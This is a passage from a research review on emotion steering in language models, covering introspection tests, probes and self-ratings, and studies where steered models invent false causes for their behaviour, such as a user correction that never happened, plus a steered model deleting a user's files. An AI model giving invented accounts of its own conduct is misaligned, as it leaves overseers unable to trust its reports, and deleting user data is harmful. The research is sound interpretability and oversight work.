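A random vector usually disturbs the output less than a meaningful vector of the same length. With vectors matched only in length, a model that merely noticed disturbance could seem to recognize pain. Ferrara therefore matched their effect, measured as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities with steering (P) and without it (Q):

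JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The sums run over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero when steering doesn't change the probabilities, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. Three random vectors, rescaled for each model and strength, came within 3% of the pain vector's average divergence.

The text-only control runs the steered model's finished transcript through the model twice, once with the vector reapplied over the task and answer and once without it. Suppose a model steered toward irritation writes "Fix it." in a review and then reports irritation. If the run without the vector also reports irritation, the original report may only reflect what the model read in the transcript. Self-access means a route from the model's state to its report that bypasses the visible text. Evidence for it requires correct reports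 that appear with the vector and disappear without it.

### Almost no reports beyond the text

Each configuration produced 17,640 reports, so the three smaller ones produced 52,920 in total. Across these three, testing pain, sadness and fear at four strengths and under three wordings gave 108 conditions, with 120 tasks in each condition. In 106 conditions, the model never named the emotion correctly with the vector on a task where it had failed to do so from the text alone, and in the other two it did so on one task each.

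The true rate could be above zero even though no cases appeared in 120 tasks. If the rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)¹²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 2.5%. Ferrara therefore puts the excess over the altered text below 2.5 percentage points in those 106 conditions. The limit for the other two is 3.9 points.

The models named pain in only one of the 36 conditions that injected it. In that condition, with ρ = 1.5 and the wording that mentioned an injected pattern, Llama named pain on 4 of 120 tasks and its text-only copy on 3. The same condition gave the only clear sign of detection. On 8 tasks, Llama reported a change without calling it pain, while the text-only copy reported no change. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that models can detect a disturbance without identifying its content, but it took a vector 1.5 times as long as the residual stream.

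The larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, named pain in none of its 2,880 pain trials. Half of those trials used a version trained to stop giving its usual denials. The original version answered that nothing had changed in every one of its 17,640 reports.

Removing the trained denials changed the answers without making them more accurate. When asked about an injected pattern, the retrained Qwen2.5-7B reported one "with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials in every condition, including sham trials, while the original model never did. This answer, like "something in my processing" in the spreadsheet trial, is therefore not evidence of insight.

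### Asking while the vector is still on

In the trials so far, the vector is on during the task and the answer but off during the question and the report. A model's report that it feels nothing "right now" might therefore be true of that moment. To address this, Ferrara left the vector on throughout, at ρ = 0.6 and ρ = 1.5.

Under the pain vector at ρ = 0.6, all of Qwen2.5-32B's reports still stated that nothing had changed, as did 93.6% of Llama's and 78.1% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Qwen2.5-7B with its denials trained away named pain in 1.9% of reports, and the other four configurations never did.

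At ρ = 1.5, between 65% and 100% of the reports contained no usable category, so a model from another family had to classify the text. By that count, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports. In the passage control, the same steered Llama found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages that it treated as someone else's writing, so the 37.8% is not good evidence of introspection. Qwen2.5-7B called itself a fake and a fraud when asked how it felt, and wrote much the same when asked about a passage on a kitchen table.

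The comparison at ρ = 1.5 has little statistical power, however. The uncertainty interval for Llama's difference runs from about −11 to +10 points, so the comparison could have missed a modest ability to report pain. The result at ρ = 0.6 is more informative because the models could still answer the question.

A steered model does not always choose the label that matches the injected emotion. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents (2026)* reports a simpler test, in which researchers steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and asked them to pick their current emotion from seven labels. At the most favourable steering strength, the matching label ranked first at 29 of 88 layers for both anger and happiness, but at only 7 for fear. The near-perfect agreement that Banayeeanzade and colleagues found in Llama is therefore a poor guide to other emotions and layers.

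### Evidence the models did not use

Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, detected differences that the models did not report. At the last token before the report, probes distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy in every configuration, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on the text-only transcripts reached 58% to 77%. In Llama, the injected state was still detectable at the final layer.

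High probe accuracy is easy to achieve because the researcher adds a large, fixed vector to earlier tokens, attention carries traces of it forward, and the probe learns from labelled examples. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the model can use it.

Training a model to report the state is a stricter test. Ferrara trained a separate adapter on 80 tasks. The text in every condition was the model's unsteered answer, so the words gave no clue to the state. On 40 new tasks, the trained models named pain, sadness and fear correctly every time, while untrained models shown the same transcripts never did. The question format therefore allowed a correct report. But the training may have created a new connection between state and report instead of enabling one that already existed.

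The training also generalized poorly. Another run trained the adapter on six vectors and tested it on five new ones. With the wording used in training, Llama named none of the new states correctly and Qwen2.5-7B named at most 6% correctly. Many of their errors reflected similarities between the vectors. Qwen called sadness "pain" in every trial and anger "fear" in 70% of trials, and in both cases the wrong label belonged to the most similar vector it had learned. A model trained this way might report injected irritation as fear.

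At ρ = 1.5, unsteered readers also saw pain in 15% to 79% of the pain-steered answers, depending on the configuration. The readers of Qwen's answers saw sadness in 19% to 73% of them as well. When an unsteered model read the same kind of answers as if it had written them and had to report on itself, it named pain in 5 of 1,800 trials.

The wording of the questions may explain part of that gap. In the research check, the model was told to disregard its answer. The first-person question began by setting the task aside, and the question about an injected pattern was about the time when the model was reading the task. "Why so curt?" instead directs the model to its own words, so it could answer from the text alone and still sound self-aware.

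### Sadness, fear, joy and calm

Pain produced the fewest reports of any state in the study. For sadness and fear, Ferrara left the vector on and compared how often the model named the injected emotion when reporting on itself and when judging the neutral passage. In six of the 20 comparisons, the model named the emotion more often about itself, and in two it named sadness less often about itself.

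| Injected emotion and model | ρ | Named about itself | Named about the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 37.2% | 7.5% |
| Fear, Qwen2.5-7B with denials trained away | 0.6 | 11.9% | 1.7% |
| Fear, Qwen2.5-32B | 1.5 | 15.8% | 0% |
| Fear, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 1.7% | 0% |
| Sadness, Qwen2.5-32B | 1.5 | 43.9% | 28.3% |
| Sadness, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 5.3% | 0.8% |

These differences are the study's best evidence, though weak, that an injected emotion can shape a self-report beyond its general effect on the model's judgement. Steering may sway answers about feelings more easily than answers about a passage, because the model can read the passage's neutral words. The larger differences also come mostly from ρ = 1.5, where many reports were barely coherent.

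Ferrara also tested joy, anger, calm and three topics (ocean, bread and music) on the smaller models, and asked about them in five additional ways. The result for calm shows why the controls are needed. After a calm injection at ρ = 1.5, Qwen2.5-7B described itself as calm in 85% of trials, but its text-only copy did so equally often, and the model also chose "calm" in 41% of sham trials.

Some effects exceeded the text-only control. When Llama had to choose between joy and sadness after a joy injection at ρ = 1.5, it chose joy in 86% of trials, compared with 60% in the control. When the retrained Qwen2.5-7B completed the sentence "Right now I feel", it named injected fear in 24% of trials and injected joy in 34%, compared with 0% and 21% in the control. Across the whole extension, the effect exceeded the control in 22 of 441 comparisons, none of which involved pain. With 95% intervals, chance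 alone could produce about 11 such results.

More often, the injected state changed the probabilities of the options without changing the model's answer. When the original Qwen2.5-7B chose between 11 options after the strongest calm injection, its probabilities, compared with those of the text-only copy, shifted most towards "calm" in 55% of tasks. Random shifts would do this in about 9% of tasks. Yet the injection rarely made the model choose the injected state more often.

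Anger is the closest of these states to irritation, and its results conflict. At ρ = 1.5, Qwen2.5-7B's preference for "anger" over "fear" was stronger than in the sham trial in 97% of trials with the vector, compared with 68% with the text. But the model picked anger less often with the vector (48%) than without it (59%). A researcher who collected only the chosen answers would conclude that the vector made the model less likely to report anger.

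### Large effects on behaviour, little in the reports

The steering was strong enough to change consequential choices. Ferrara gave Qwen2.5-32B a task from Tagliabue and colleagues in which the model must press one of two buttons. In one version, one button permanently deleted the user's poems and family photographs, and the other turned on a desk lamp. The model pressed the delete button in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain vector, 16% to 29% under the sadness vector, and none without steering.

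These choices do not show that the model wanted to do harm. Tagliabue and colleagues asked the steered 32B model which button would be better to press and which would be worse, and on 52% of prompts it named the harmful button in answer to both questions. Its accuracy on factual questions hardly changed, at 69% with steering and 68.5% without.

In another version, one button was supposed to relieve the model's pain but deleted the user's files, and the other did nothing. Ferrara found that the pain vector raised the original 32B model's deletion rate from zero to 38%. Much of this was a preference for whichever button came first, since the model deleted the files in 67% of trials when the deletion button came first and in 9% when it came second. Across this and two similar button pairs, Ferrara asked the research-check question after each choice the model made under the pain vector. The model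 named pain in none of its 1,212 reports, including the 373 that followed a harmful choice.

### A denial is not a wrong cause

None of these questions asked why anything had changed. The options listed only states, and the free-text version asked the model to describe what it noticed. The most common failure was therefore denial, which names no cause, so the study does not measure how often models misattribute the change.

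It also doesn't predict how the same models would answer "why so curt?" That question assumes the tone changed, so "nothing changed" is a less natural reply. A model that detects no internal change might then attribute its tone to the user's message or the duplicate row, or say that it cannot tell. Counting those answers would require the same sham and text-only controls with this question.

### Eight models and a signal in their confidence

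Models can also fail to report changes that have nothing to do with pain. In the earlier study, Ferrara altered the activations of eight open-weight models from seven families in ways that carried no emotion, such as scaling them or replacing them with others. The models then had to report whether their computation had changed. The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered trial gets a higher detection score than a sham trial, with ties counting as half. Over 11,216 pairs of trials from the two models Ferrara tested most, the AUROC was 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5.

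Two models performed at chance, but in opposite ways. Qwen2.5-7B almost always answered that nothing had changed. Mistral-7B reported a change in 95% of altered trials, but also in 90% of sham trials.

The study has two problems that the single figure doesn't show. Many answers were unreadable, and counting them as "no change" instead of dropping them moved the estimate from slightly above chance to below it. Also, the random vectors were closely matched to the real intervention in how much they disrupted the model in only one case. Neither problem hides a positive result, though, because no model convincingly beat even the sham control.

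Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" in 94 altered and 96 sham trials, but its average stated confidence in that answer was 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham. The confidence figures alone separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the largest of eight such results, so chance may have inflated it. Still, stated confidence might reveal a change even when the model reports none.

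### Asking for a rating changes what it measures

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared models' numerical ratings of themselves with the states those ratings should describe. The researchers generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes tracked four states in the residual stream: happy or sad, interested or bored, focused or distracted, and impulsive or planning. After each answer, the researchers used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model for a rating from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was "right now".

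They read the rating from the model's probabilities instead of sampling one digit:

r = Σ i · p(i), for i from 0 to 9

A model that assigns 70% probability to "5" and 30% to "6" has a rating of 5.3. Averaging this way reveals small shifts that a single digit would hide.

Martorell and Bianchi measured how the rating question itself affected the probe scores. They read the probes at the start of the model's next message, after either the rating question or the user's real next message. The rating question moved the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous answer moved them by the same amount, so the emotional wording did not cause the shift.

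The ratings mostly followed the model's state after the question had shifted it. On average across the models, a one-standard-deviation rise in the probe score before the question went with a rise of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. The same rise in the score after the question went with a rise of 0.09 to 0.33. Some of that closer match may be automatic, because the same computation produces the later score and the rating. But the weak link to the earlier state is a problem for studying mood shifts, because a researcher who asks for an irritation rating after the curt review wants to know the state during the review, and the rating is a poor measure of that.

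When Martorell and Bianchi steered a model along a probe's direction and asked for the matching rating, the rating shifted the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. Averaged over the models, ratings differed by 0.9 to 2.1 points on the ten-point scale between steering down and steering up. Martorell and Bianchi also compared eight of these combinations, in the two smallest Llama models, with 20 random directions of the same length. In four of the eight, steering along the probe's direction had a larger effect than steering along any of the random directions.

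Steering a state can change a rating, but you can't tell from the rating which state was steered. The rating followed the probe for the same state more closely than any of the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the happiness rating tracked the interest probe far better than the happiness probe. The models also rated themselves and the user similarly, although the two ratings became more distinct in larger models.

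## The causes models name for behaviour that steering produced

A user who asks a model "why so curt?" wants a cause, which ratings and labels of its state don't provide. No published study appears to have asked that question of a model steered with an emotion and counted the causes it named, and there don't seem to be any published transcripts of such explanations. The best evidence on models naming wrong causes therefore comes from experiments that steered a model's topic or decisions, and those results may not hold for moods.

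In the spreadsheet trial, the model could draw a plausible but false explanation for its curt review from the user's brief message, the duplicated freight cost, the review itself, or what it learned in training about how people and assistants usually account for being brief. None of these mentions the steering vector.

Without steering, the causes visible in the text are often the real ones. In transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, the "frustrated" vector was active when a program's interface did not respond as expected, and the "panicked" vector was active when the model counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20. If the model had attributed its agitation to that mismatch, it would have been roughly right. Under steering, the same kind of answer is wrong because the researcher has produced the emotion without the circumstances that usually cause it.

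### How an injected emotion acquires an object

Emotions in human writing are usually about something, and so are those in the few published samples of emotion-steered text. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 9B questions designed to elicit one emotion while steering it towards another. When asked to play an art lover in front of a deeply moving painting, the model called the painting "a raw outpouring of the soul" without steering and "an insult" that deserved scorn with an anger vector. When asked to play a starving diner watching a waiter bring a steak, the model steered with a calm vector wrote as if it were already eating and credited the steak with leaving it "finally at peace".

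These answers are not clear misattributions, because the art question was about feelings toward the painting, and an angry answer therefore had to be about the painting.

In an example from the blog post *i gave llms emotional damage*, Qwen2.5-7B wrote angrily about things the prompt hadn't mentioned. The prompt asked it to comfort Alice, whose dog had died, and gave no cause of death. With the anger vector at a fifth of its full size, the model offered condolences and then wrote a rant against the cancer that it said had killed the dog. At half size, it threatened an unknown person who it said had touched the dog's bones, then produced strings of repeated letters. At full size, it wrote gibberish.

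The vector came from contrasting angry with non-angry answers to 20 questions, so it is unlikely to have carried the idea of cancer. More likely, the model introduced cancer as something to blame that fitted both the anger and the dog's death. If Alice had then asked why the model was so angry, it could have cited the cancer, and its own earlier text would have supported the answer. Nobody asked the model that question, and the post shows only one response per setting, so this only illustrates how steering might create evidence for a wrong explanation.

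### A correction the user never made

The clearest cases of a model attributing its behaviour to the conversation are in Ou (2026), *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Ou tested six of them, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on simple requests such as a haiku about a cellphone. While the model read the request, Ou added activity recorded from the same model as it prepared to write about something else, such as a quark. Ou added nothing while the model answered.

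In the four models whose haikus Ou could score reliably, 95 of 96 haikus were about the injected topic. When Ou asked the models to quote the request word for word, they gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 model-topic pairs.

At this stage the models' reasoning never mentioned the real topic, so they had nothing to explain. Ou then added a warning to the prompt. The vague version was only a note that something was off, another was an instruction to re-read the request and check its subject, and the explicit version named the true topic. For R1-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, Ou counted how often the reasoning contained an invented story about the user, such as a correction or a change of mind.

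| Warning | Invented story about the user (R1-Qwen-7B) | Haiku on the injected topic only (four models) | Haiku on the true topic only (four models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 8% | 80% | 4% |
| Re-read the request | 33% | 77% | 4% |
| Explicit | 46% | 92% | 3% |

In one case, the user asked for a haiku about a quark and the injected topic was an antibiotic. The model wrote in its reasoning that the user had first asked for a quark but "then corrected themselves and said antibiotics". In another, the user asked for blockchain and the injected topic was mitochondria. The model wrote that the user "probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake", but still produced a haiku about mitochondria. The model sometimes described the injected topic as the correction and sometimes as the original request, but the haiku was about the injected topic either way.

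Across the three warnings, 29% of the chains contained such a story, and the other 71% only asserted the injected topic. Even when the prompt presented a contradiction, the model invented a cause in fewer than half of the chains at every level of warning.

Ou thinks the increase occurs because the model invents more as the evidence against its belief becomes more direct. The wording of the warnings may also explain part of it. The explicit warning, which said that "the user asked for" the true topic, mentioned both the user and a second topic, which are most of the elements of a story about a user's correction. The vague warning mentioned neither. Ou also told the model outright that someone had tampered with it. This left the topic unchanged, but Ou gives no count of the causes the model named in response.

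The stories are also polite, with the user having made a slip or had second thoughts and the model glad to help. Ou suggests that assistant training gives the false explanation this form. That seems plausible but is untested, because the study did not include a model without such training. Leading models gave a suggestively different explanation when Ou showed them the cases without mentioning the injection. They blamed faults in training or software, while the injected model's own stories were about the user.

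#### Misreading or false explanation?

The model may only have misread its prompt. If the injection changed its representation of the request, then "the user asked for a quark" is a faithful report of a corrupted reading. To address this, Ou applied the injection only to a neutral instruction at the end of the prompt, leaving the request and the explicit warning untouched. R1-Qwen-7B still misquoted the topic in 7 of 8 cases. When Ou instead put the wrong topic in the prompt as plain text, the same warning did correct the model. These results make a simple misreading less likely. Either way, the model invented the correction, because no message in the conversation contains one.

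A bigger problem here is that an ordinary steering vector did not have this effect. Ou also built one by contrasting prompts, much as researchers build emotion vectors, and tried it at various layers and strengths. At low strengths, the model stayed on the true topic. In 26 of the 32 settings strong enough to force the new topic, the text collapsed into repetition, and the model never misquoted its request while remaining coherent. Ordinary assistant training also seems insufficient to produce the effect, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, showed it only weakly in a small test. An emotion vector in such a model may therefore never produce a firm false belief about what the user said.

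A model also has less to explain away when steering changes its mood than when it changes its topic. If a user asks for a haiku about a cellphone and the model writes one about a quark, the haiku contradicts the request. A curt review of a spreadsheet still does what the user asked.

Some of Ou's tests injected changes of manner, which are closer to a change of tone. One test injected an instruction to write only in French, and another injected a rule to answer haiku requests with a sonnet. When asked afterwards whether the user had requested this, R1-Qwen-7B insisted that they had. A specific correction restored the English or the haiku, but in its reasoning the model then treated the user as having changed their mind. In the spreadsheet example, the equivalent explanation would be "you asked me to be direct".

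These are single transcripts, though. The injected content was also an instruction, so it is not very surprising that the model treated it as something the user had said. An irritation vector comes from stories about irritated characters, so a model might connect it with a person or an obstacle instead.

### Reasons found in the task

A model can also justify steered behaviour by pointing to the task. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a weather service. They recorded the activations of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the first word of reasoning. The steering vector was the average activation in cases that ended in a tool call minus the average in cases that didn't. Adding it pushed the model towards calling a tool, and subtracting it pushed the model away.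 A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed the decision.

In one test the user said "play baby Shark", and the only available tool changed the volume. The unsteered model replied that it could not play music. When steered towards calling the tool, the model reasoned that setting the volume might be what the user wanted, and set it to 100.

A subtler case came from steering a model away from making a tool call. A user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the unsteered model searched for one straight away. The steered model cited the example "New York, NY" in the tool's documentation, treated the missing state in the user's request as a problem, and asked for more information. Its reasoning was nearly three times as long as the unsteered model's.

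The explanation in the salon case closely resembles a model's claim that the duplicate freight cost caused its tone. The documentation did contain that example, and a state might have been useful. But the unsteered model had the same documentation and searched anyway, so the missing state does not explain why the steered model stopped.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare steered responses with unsteered ones to see how common such reasoning was. Each judge chose one of six descriptions of what had changed. "Invented support" meant the steered model made up facts, default values or user intentions to justify its action. "Problem dismissed" meant the model acknowledged an obstacle, such as the wrong tool, and then dismissed it for weak reasons.

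| Model and benchmark | Decisions changed to a call at low, medium and high strength | Invented support, at high strength | Problem dismissed, at high strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 16%, 38%, 62% | 53 of 58 | 5 of 58 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 11%, 32%, 53% | 21 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 3%, 13%, 21% | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 29%, 52%, 79% | 23 of 47 | 20 of 47 |

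The last two columns cover only the 161 changed decisions that both judges described in the same way. Invented support appeared in 108 of them and a dismissed problem in 48.

The results were very different when steering made a model give up a call it would otherwise have made. The judges agreed on 88 such decisions, and only 4 of them involved invented support. In 61, the model mainly hesitated at length or wavered between actions, and in 23 it argued smoothly for its new choice.

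Much of this asymmetry probably arises because calling a tool requires values, such as a city or a volume, while declining does not. If the user hasn't provided those values, the model has to make them up. "Invented support" therefore includes both false reasons and details the model needed to complete the call, so not all 108 cases are false explanations. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have made them more likely to find fault with it.

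Stronger steering generally changed more decisions, as the table shows. But the judges examined only the highest strength, so the study can't show whether the reasoning becomes more or less inventive as steering weakens.

#### False premises and conclusions that do not follow

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied reasoning across a range of steering strengths. They asked five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters yes-or-no questions about sport, logic, history and manners. They built a vector from activations recorded before the reasoning began, then used it to push the models from the correct answer to the wrong one.

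When the answer changed, GPT-5-mini judged whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. A sample of 200 judged traces broke down as follows:

| Reasoning for the wrong answer | Traces |
|---|---|
| False premise, conclusion follows | 47 |
| True premises, conclusion does not follow | 40 |
| False premise, and the conclusion does not follow | 108 |
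| Neither fault | 5 |

The last row must contain judging errors, since sound reasoning can't lead to a wrong answer. The judge was also somewhat inconsistent. When Cox and colleagues gave it the same 200 traces again, it assigned the same label to 81.5% of them.

One steered model falsely stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its answer that a sentence about him was plausible. Another model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, repeated this correctly, and then concluded that it was implausible.

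The share of traces with both faults generally grew as steering got stronger. At least part of this increase came from a general breakdown, because random vectors of the same length also changed answers. At high strengths they did so about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. At weaker settings, more traces had only one of the two faults. At strength 2 on a scale that went up to 20, Qwen2.5-1.5B defended "telling on people" by equating it with whistleblowing. This reading is a stretch rather than an outright fabrication, and a user could easily miss it. A mild mood shift might produce similar explanations, although neither study's strengths convert directly to the relative strength ρ.

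#### When the invented reason is also a cause

The reasoning a model has written becomes input for its answer. Once a steered model has written that Messi is a basketball player, that sentence may help produce the answer "plausible". The stated reason would then be a real cause of the answer, even though the premise is false and the vector produced it. The same could happen with a mood. If a steered model wrote "this file is careless work" early in a review, the phrase could make the rest of the review harsher. A later explanation that cited the carelessness would then be partly true, but it would omit the vector.

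The limes answer can't be explained this way, because the written reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. Cox and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the vector can influence the answer without acting through the reasoning. They also point out a simpler possibility, that the vector directly favoured one option, since the steering stayed on while the model wrote its final answer.

It is unclear whether this extends to larger reasoning models. Cox and colleagues had almost no success in steering the answers of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, while Esakkiraja and colleagues changed up to 79% of decisions in smaller ones. The two teams used different tasks and vectors, so the difference in results may not be due to the model's training.

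Both teams studied reasons that a model writes before it acts, whereas "Why so curt?" comes after the model has written the review it has to explain.

### A word the model says it intended

Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 about an answer it had apparently already given. The model had to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Normally, Opus 4.1 correctly answered that it was an accident.

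Lindsey then repeated the trial, injecting a "bread" vector while the model read the original sentence, before the planted word. This time the model accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why bread had come to mind, but it later called that explanation odd and withdrew it. With another word, the made-up reason was plausible enough for the model to state it confidently.

To measure the effect, Lindsey ran 50 pairs of sentences and planted words and recorded the apology rate, the share of trials in which the model called the word an accident. The controls narrow down what lowers this rate:

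| Injection | When | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | How often the model normally disowns the word |
| The planted word's vector | While the model reads the sentence | Whether earlier activity can make the word seem intended |
| Another word's vector | While the model reads the sentence | Whether any disturbance has the same effect |
| The planted word's vector | During the later question | Whether the vector simply makes the model more accepting of the word |

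Injecting the matching vector before the planted word, within a certain range of layers, significantly lowered the apology rate. Injecting it during the later question had no similar effect. The drop somewhat overstates how often the model settled on the false claim, because Lindsey did not count a trial as an apology if the model first claimed the word and then retracted the claim.

Injection worked best at a layer slightly past the model's halfway point and had no effect at the deeper layer that worked best in Lindsey's detection test. An injection might therefore change what a model says it intended without making it report anything unusual, although Lindsey did not test both effects on the same trials.

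The answer "I meant to say it" has some basis in the model's activity, because it depends on what the model represented before the word appeared. Lindsey takes this as evidence of a limited kind of introspection. The claim is false only because Lindsey created that earlier activity and wrote the word. The reason the model gives for thinking of bread has no such basis, since only the injection put bread there. A single answer can therefore combine a claim that reflects an internal state with an invented explanation of how that state arose.

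A less introspective process could produce the same result. The injection might make the sentence seem related to bread, and the model might then judge again, from the text, that "bread" is a natural response. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities between recalling an earlier intention and working out the answer again from the text, and the controls do not fully separate the two.

A model steered toward irritation might similarly explain the curt review by saying "I meant to be direct". If the irritation vector was active before and during the review, the same mechanism could make the curtness seem intended. This answer would be harder to mark as wrong than the one about bread, because here the model did write the words. It would be a misattribution if the model gave its intention as the full reason for the change in tone.

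#### Details that fill a gap

Lindsey's detection test also suggests that models may draw on the wording of the prompt when their internal state provides little content. After an injection derived from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly linked the injected pattern to loudness or shouting, and added that it was "overly intense" and stood out unnaturally. Lindsey cautions that these added details may be embellishments, probably prompted by the test's wording.

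When Lindsey injected concept vectors with their signs reversed, which gives them no obvious meaning, the model still named specific concepts, including "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no visible pattern. When the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 reported an injected thought where there was none, it most often named "apple" or "elephant". These errors are about the content of a thought rather than the cause of a behaviour, but a model that answers "elephant" when asked what a thought is about could just as well cite a brief message from the user when asked what caused its behaviour.

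### Traits and claims about the model's own nature

The closest experiment on emotion steering and lasting traits is about claims of consciousness. In 2026, a researcher steered Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B with ten emotion vectors, five pleasant ones such as "blissful" and five unpleasant ones such as "terrified". At their strongest, the injected vectors were a tenth of the usual length of the residual stream vector. While being steered, the models answered yes-or-no questions such as whether they had subjective experience, genuine desires or reliable access to their own inner states.

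The researcher measured the logit gap between "yes" and "no" and compared its movement on these questions with its movement on 20 factual ones:

E = (mean shift on six questions about the self) − (mean shift on 20 factual questions)

E was clearly positive under several of the pleasant vectors, though it should be about zero if steering merely disturbed every answer. In the larger model, the gap on the question about desires rose by about 13 to 15, and a rise of 13 would turn a 99% "no" into a near-certain "yes". Unpleasant vectors had more mixed effects and sometimes made the models less likely to say they were doing well.

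Overall, though, the effect was not statistically significant. If the vectors had no specific effect, differences at least this large would still appear in about 9% of such experiments on Qwen3-32B and 13% on Qwen3-235B (p ≈ 0.09 and 0.13). In Qwen3-32B, emotion vectors did not significantly outperform a random vector, and in Qwen3-235B they did not clearly outperform the average of all the emotion vectors. Answers to questions about the model that had nothing to do with feelings, such as whether it was a language model, also shifted, by 48% as much as answers to the main questions in Qwen3-32B and 29% as much in Qwen3-235B.

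The researcher suggests that pleasant vectors may shift the model towards portraying a more human-like speaker, who would naturally claim feelings and desires. If so, steering could change both the tone of an answer and the character the model describes as its own. A model might then explain its warmth by saying that it cares about people, even though the vector had produced both the warmth and the claim. The experiment doesn't show this happening, because the researcher asked the models only for a yes or no, not for an explanation of their tone.

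No published result seems to show a model attributing a steered mood to a stable trait. When steered with Ferrara's pain vector, Qwen2.5-7B called itself a fraud, which sounds like a lasting flaw, but the remark was part of a description of feelings, not an explanation of its tone.

There is still some reason to expect models to cite their character traits. Anthropic describes its later training as teaching the model to play a character, Claude, whose developers specify traits such as helpfulness and honesty but can't cover every situation. They probably didn't cover requests to explain a change of tone that has no visible cause, and the model can easily answer from the character's known traits. "I try to be direct and honest" would fit almost any curt review, whether or not the model was steered.

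## Measuring how often the wrong cause is named

The misattribution rate is the share of steered trials in which the injection changes the model's tone, the model doesn't detect a change in its state, and it then names a false cause, such as "I try to be direct and honest." Nobody appears to have published this rate for a steered mood. Several studies have measured parts of it, and two experiments without steering have measured related errors.

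### Three factors and an invented example

The rate is the product of three probabilities:

M = P(T) × P(U | T) × P(F | T, U)

T means the injection changed the tone, U means the model did not detect a change, and F means it named a false cause. The bar means "given that", so the last factor covers only trials in which the tone changed and the model did not detect a change.

Suppose a researcher runs the spreadsheet trial 1,000 times at each of three strengths of the irritation vector. The numbers in this table are invented.

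| Strength | Tone changes | Change goes undetected | False cause named | Misattributions per 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 95% | 40% | 38 |
| Medium | 70% | 80% | 50% | 280 |
| Strong | 95% | 40% | 20% | 76 |

The rate at which the model names the wrong cause rises from 3.8% with the weak injection to 28% with the medium one, then falls to 7.6% with the strong one. With the weak injection, most reviews stay friendly, so there is little to explain. With the medium one, most reviews turn curt, and the model seldom notices but still writes well enough to give a plausible explanation. With the strong one, the tone nearly always changes, but the model notices more often, and many of its answers are abuse or broken text that names no cause.

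Misattributions make up 38%, 40% and 8% of the trials in which the tone changed. This share hardly rises between the weak and medium injections. The rate across all trials rises mostly because the tone changed more often. A study that reports a single percentage should specify whether it covers all trials or only those in which the tone changed.

The predicted rise and fall could be wrong. When the vector was off during the question, Ferrara's unmodified models almost never reported a change at any strength. If 99% of changes went undetected in the bottom row, the rate would still fall, to 19%, but only because models name fewer causes when their answers are broken. If the share of false causes also stayed at 50%, the rate would climb to 47% instead of falling.

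The product also leaves out cases where a model detects a change but names the wrong cause, which might happen if the question suggested that researchers had retrained its weights. A researcher could count those cases separately and add them to the product to get the total.

### Which factors researchers have measured

The first factor has the best data. In the human evaluation for *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 7, average perceived disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the strongest setting, while surprise fell from 1.47 to 1.18. The first factor therefore depends heavily on the emotion. But these averages don't give a probability, because a two-point rise in the mean anger rating could mean that every text became a little angrier or that a third of them became furious.

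Automatic scoring could also miss many irritated reviews. In that study, steering towards anger produced text that human raters found much angrier, but an emotion classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5.

Ferrara gives an upper bound on the first factor. In the three smaller configurations, the steered answer differed from the sham answer in 79% to 100% of tasks, depending on the vector and its strength. A review's tone can't change unless its wording does, so the tone changed in at most that share of tasks and perhaps in far fewer. The same study puts the second factor close to one for the models without an adapter, at least when the vector is off during the question.

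No study has measured the third factor for moods. The closest measurement is for injected topics, where Ou found an invented story about the user in 29% of one model's reasoning after a warning. Some evidence suggests that the third factor may fall at high steering strength. Cox and colleagues found that incoherent reasoning became more common as steering grew stronger, but they steered yes-or-no answers, not moods.

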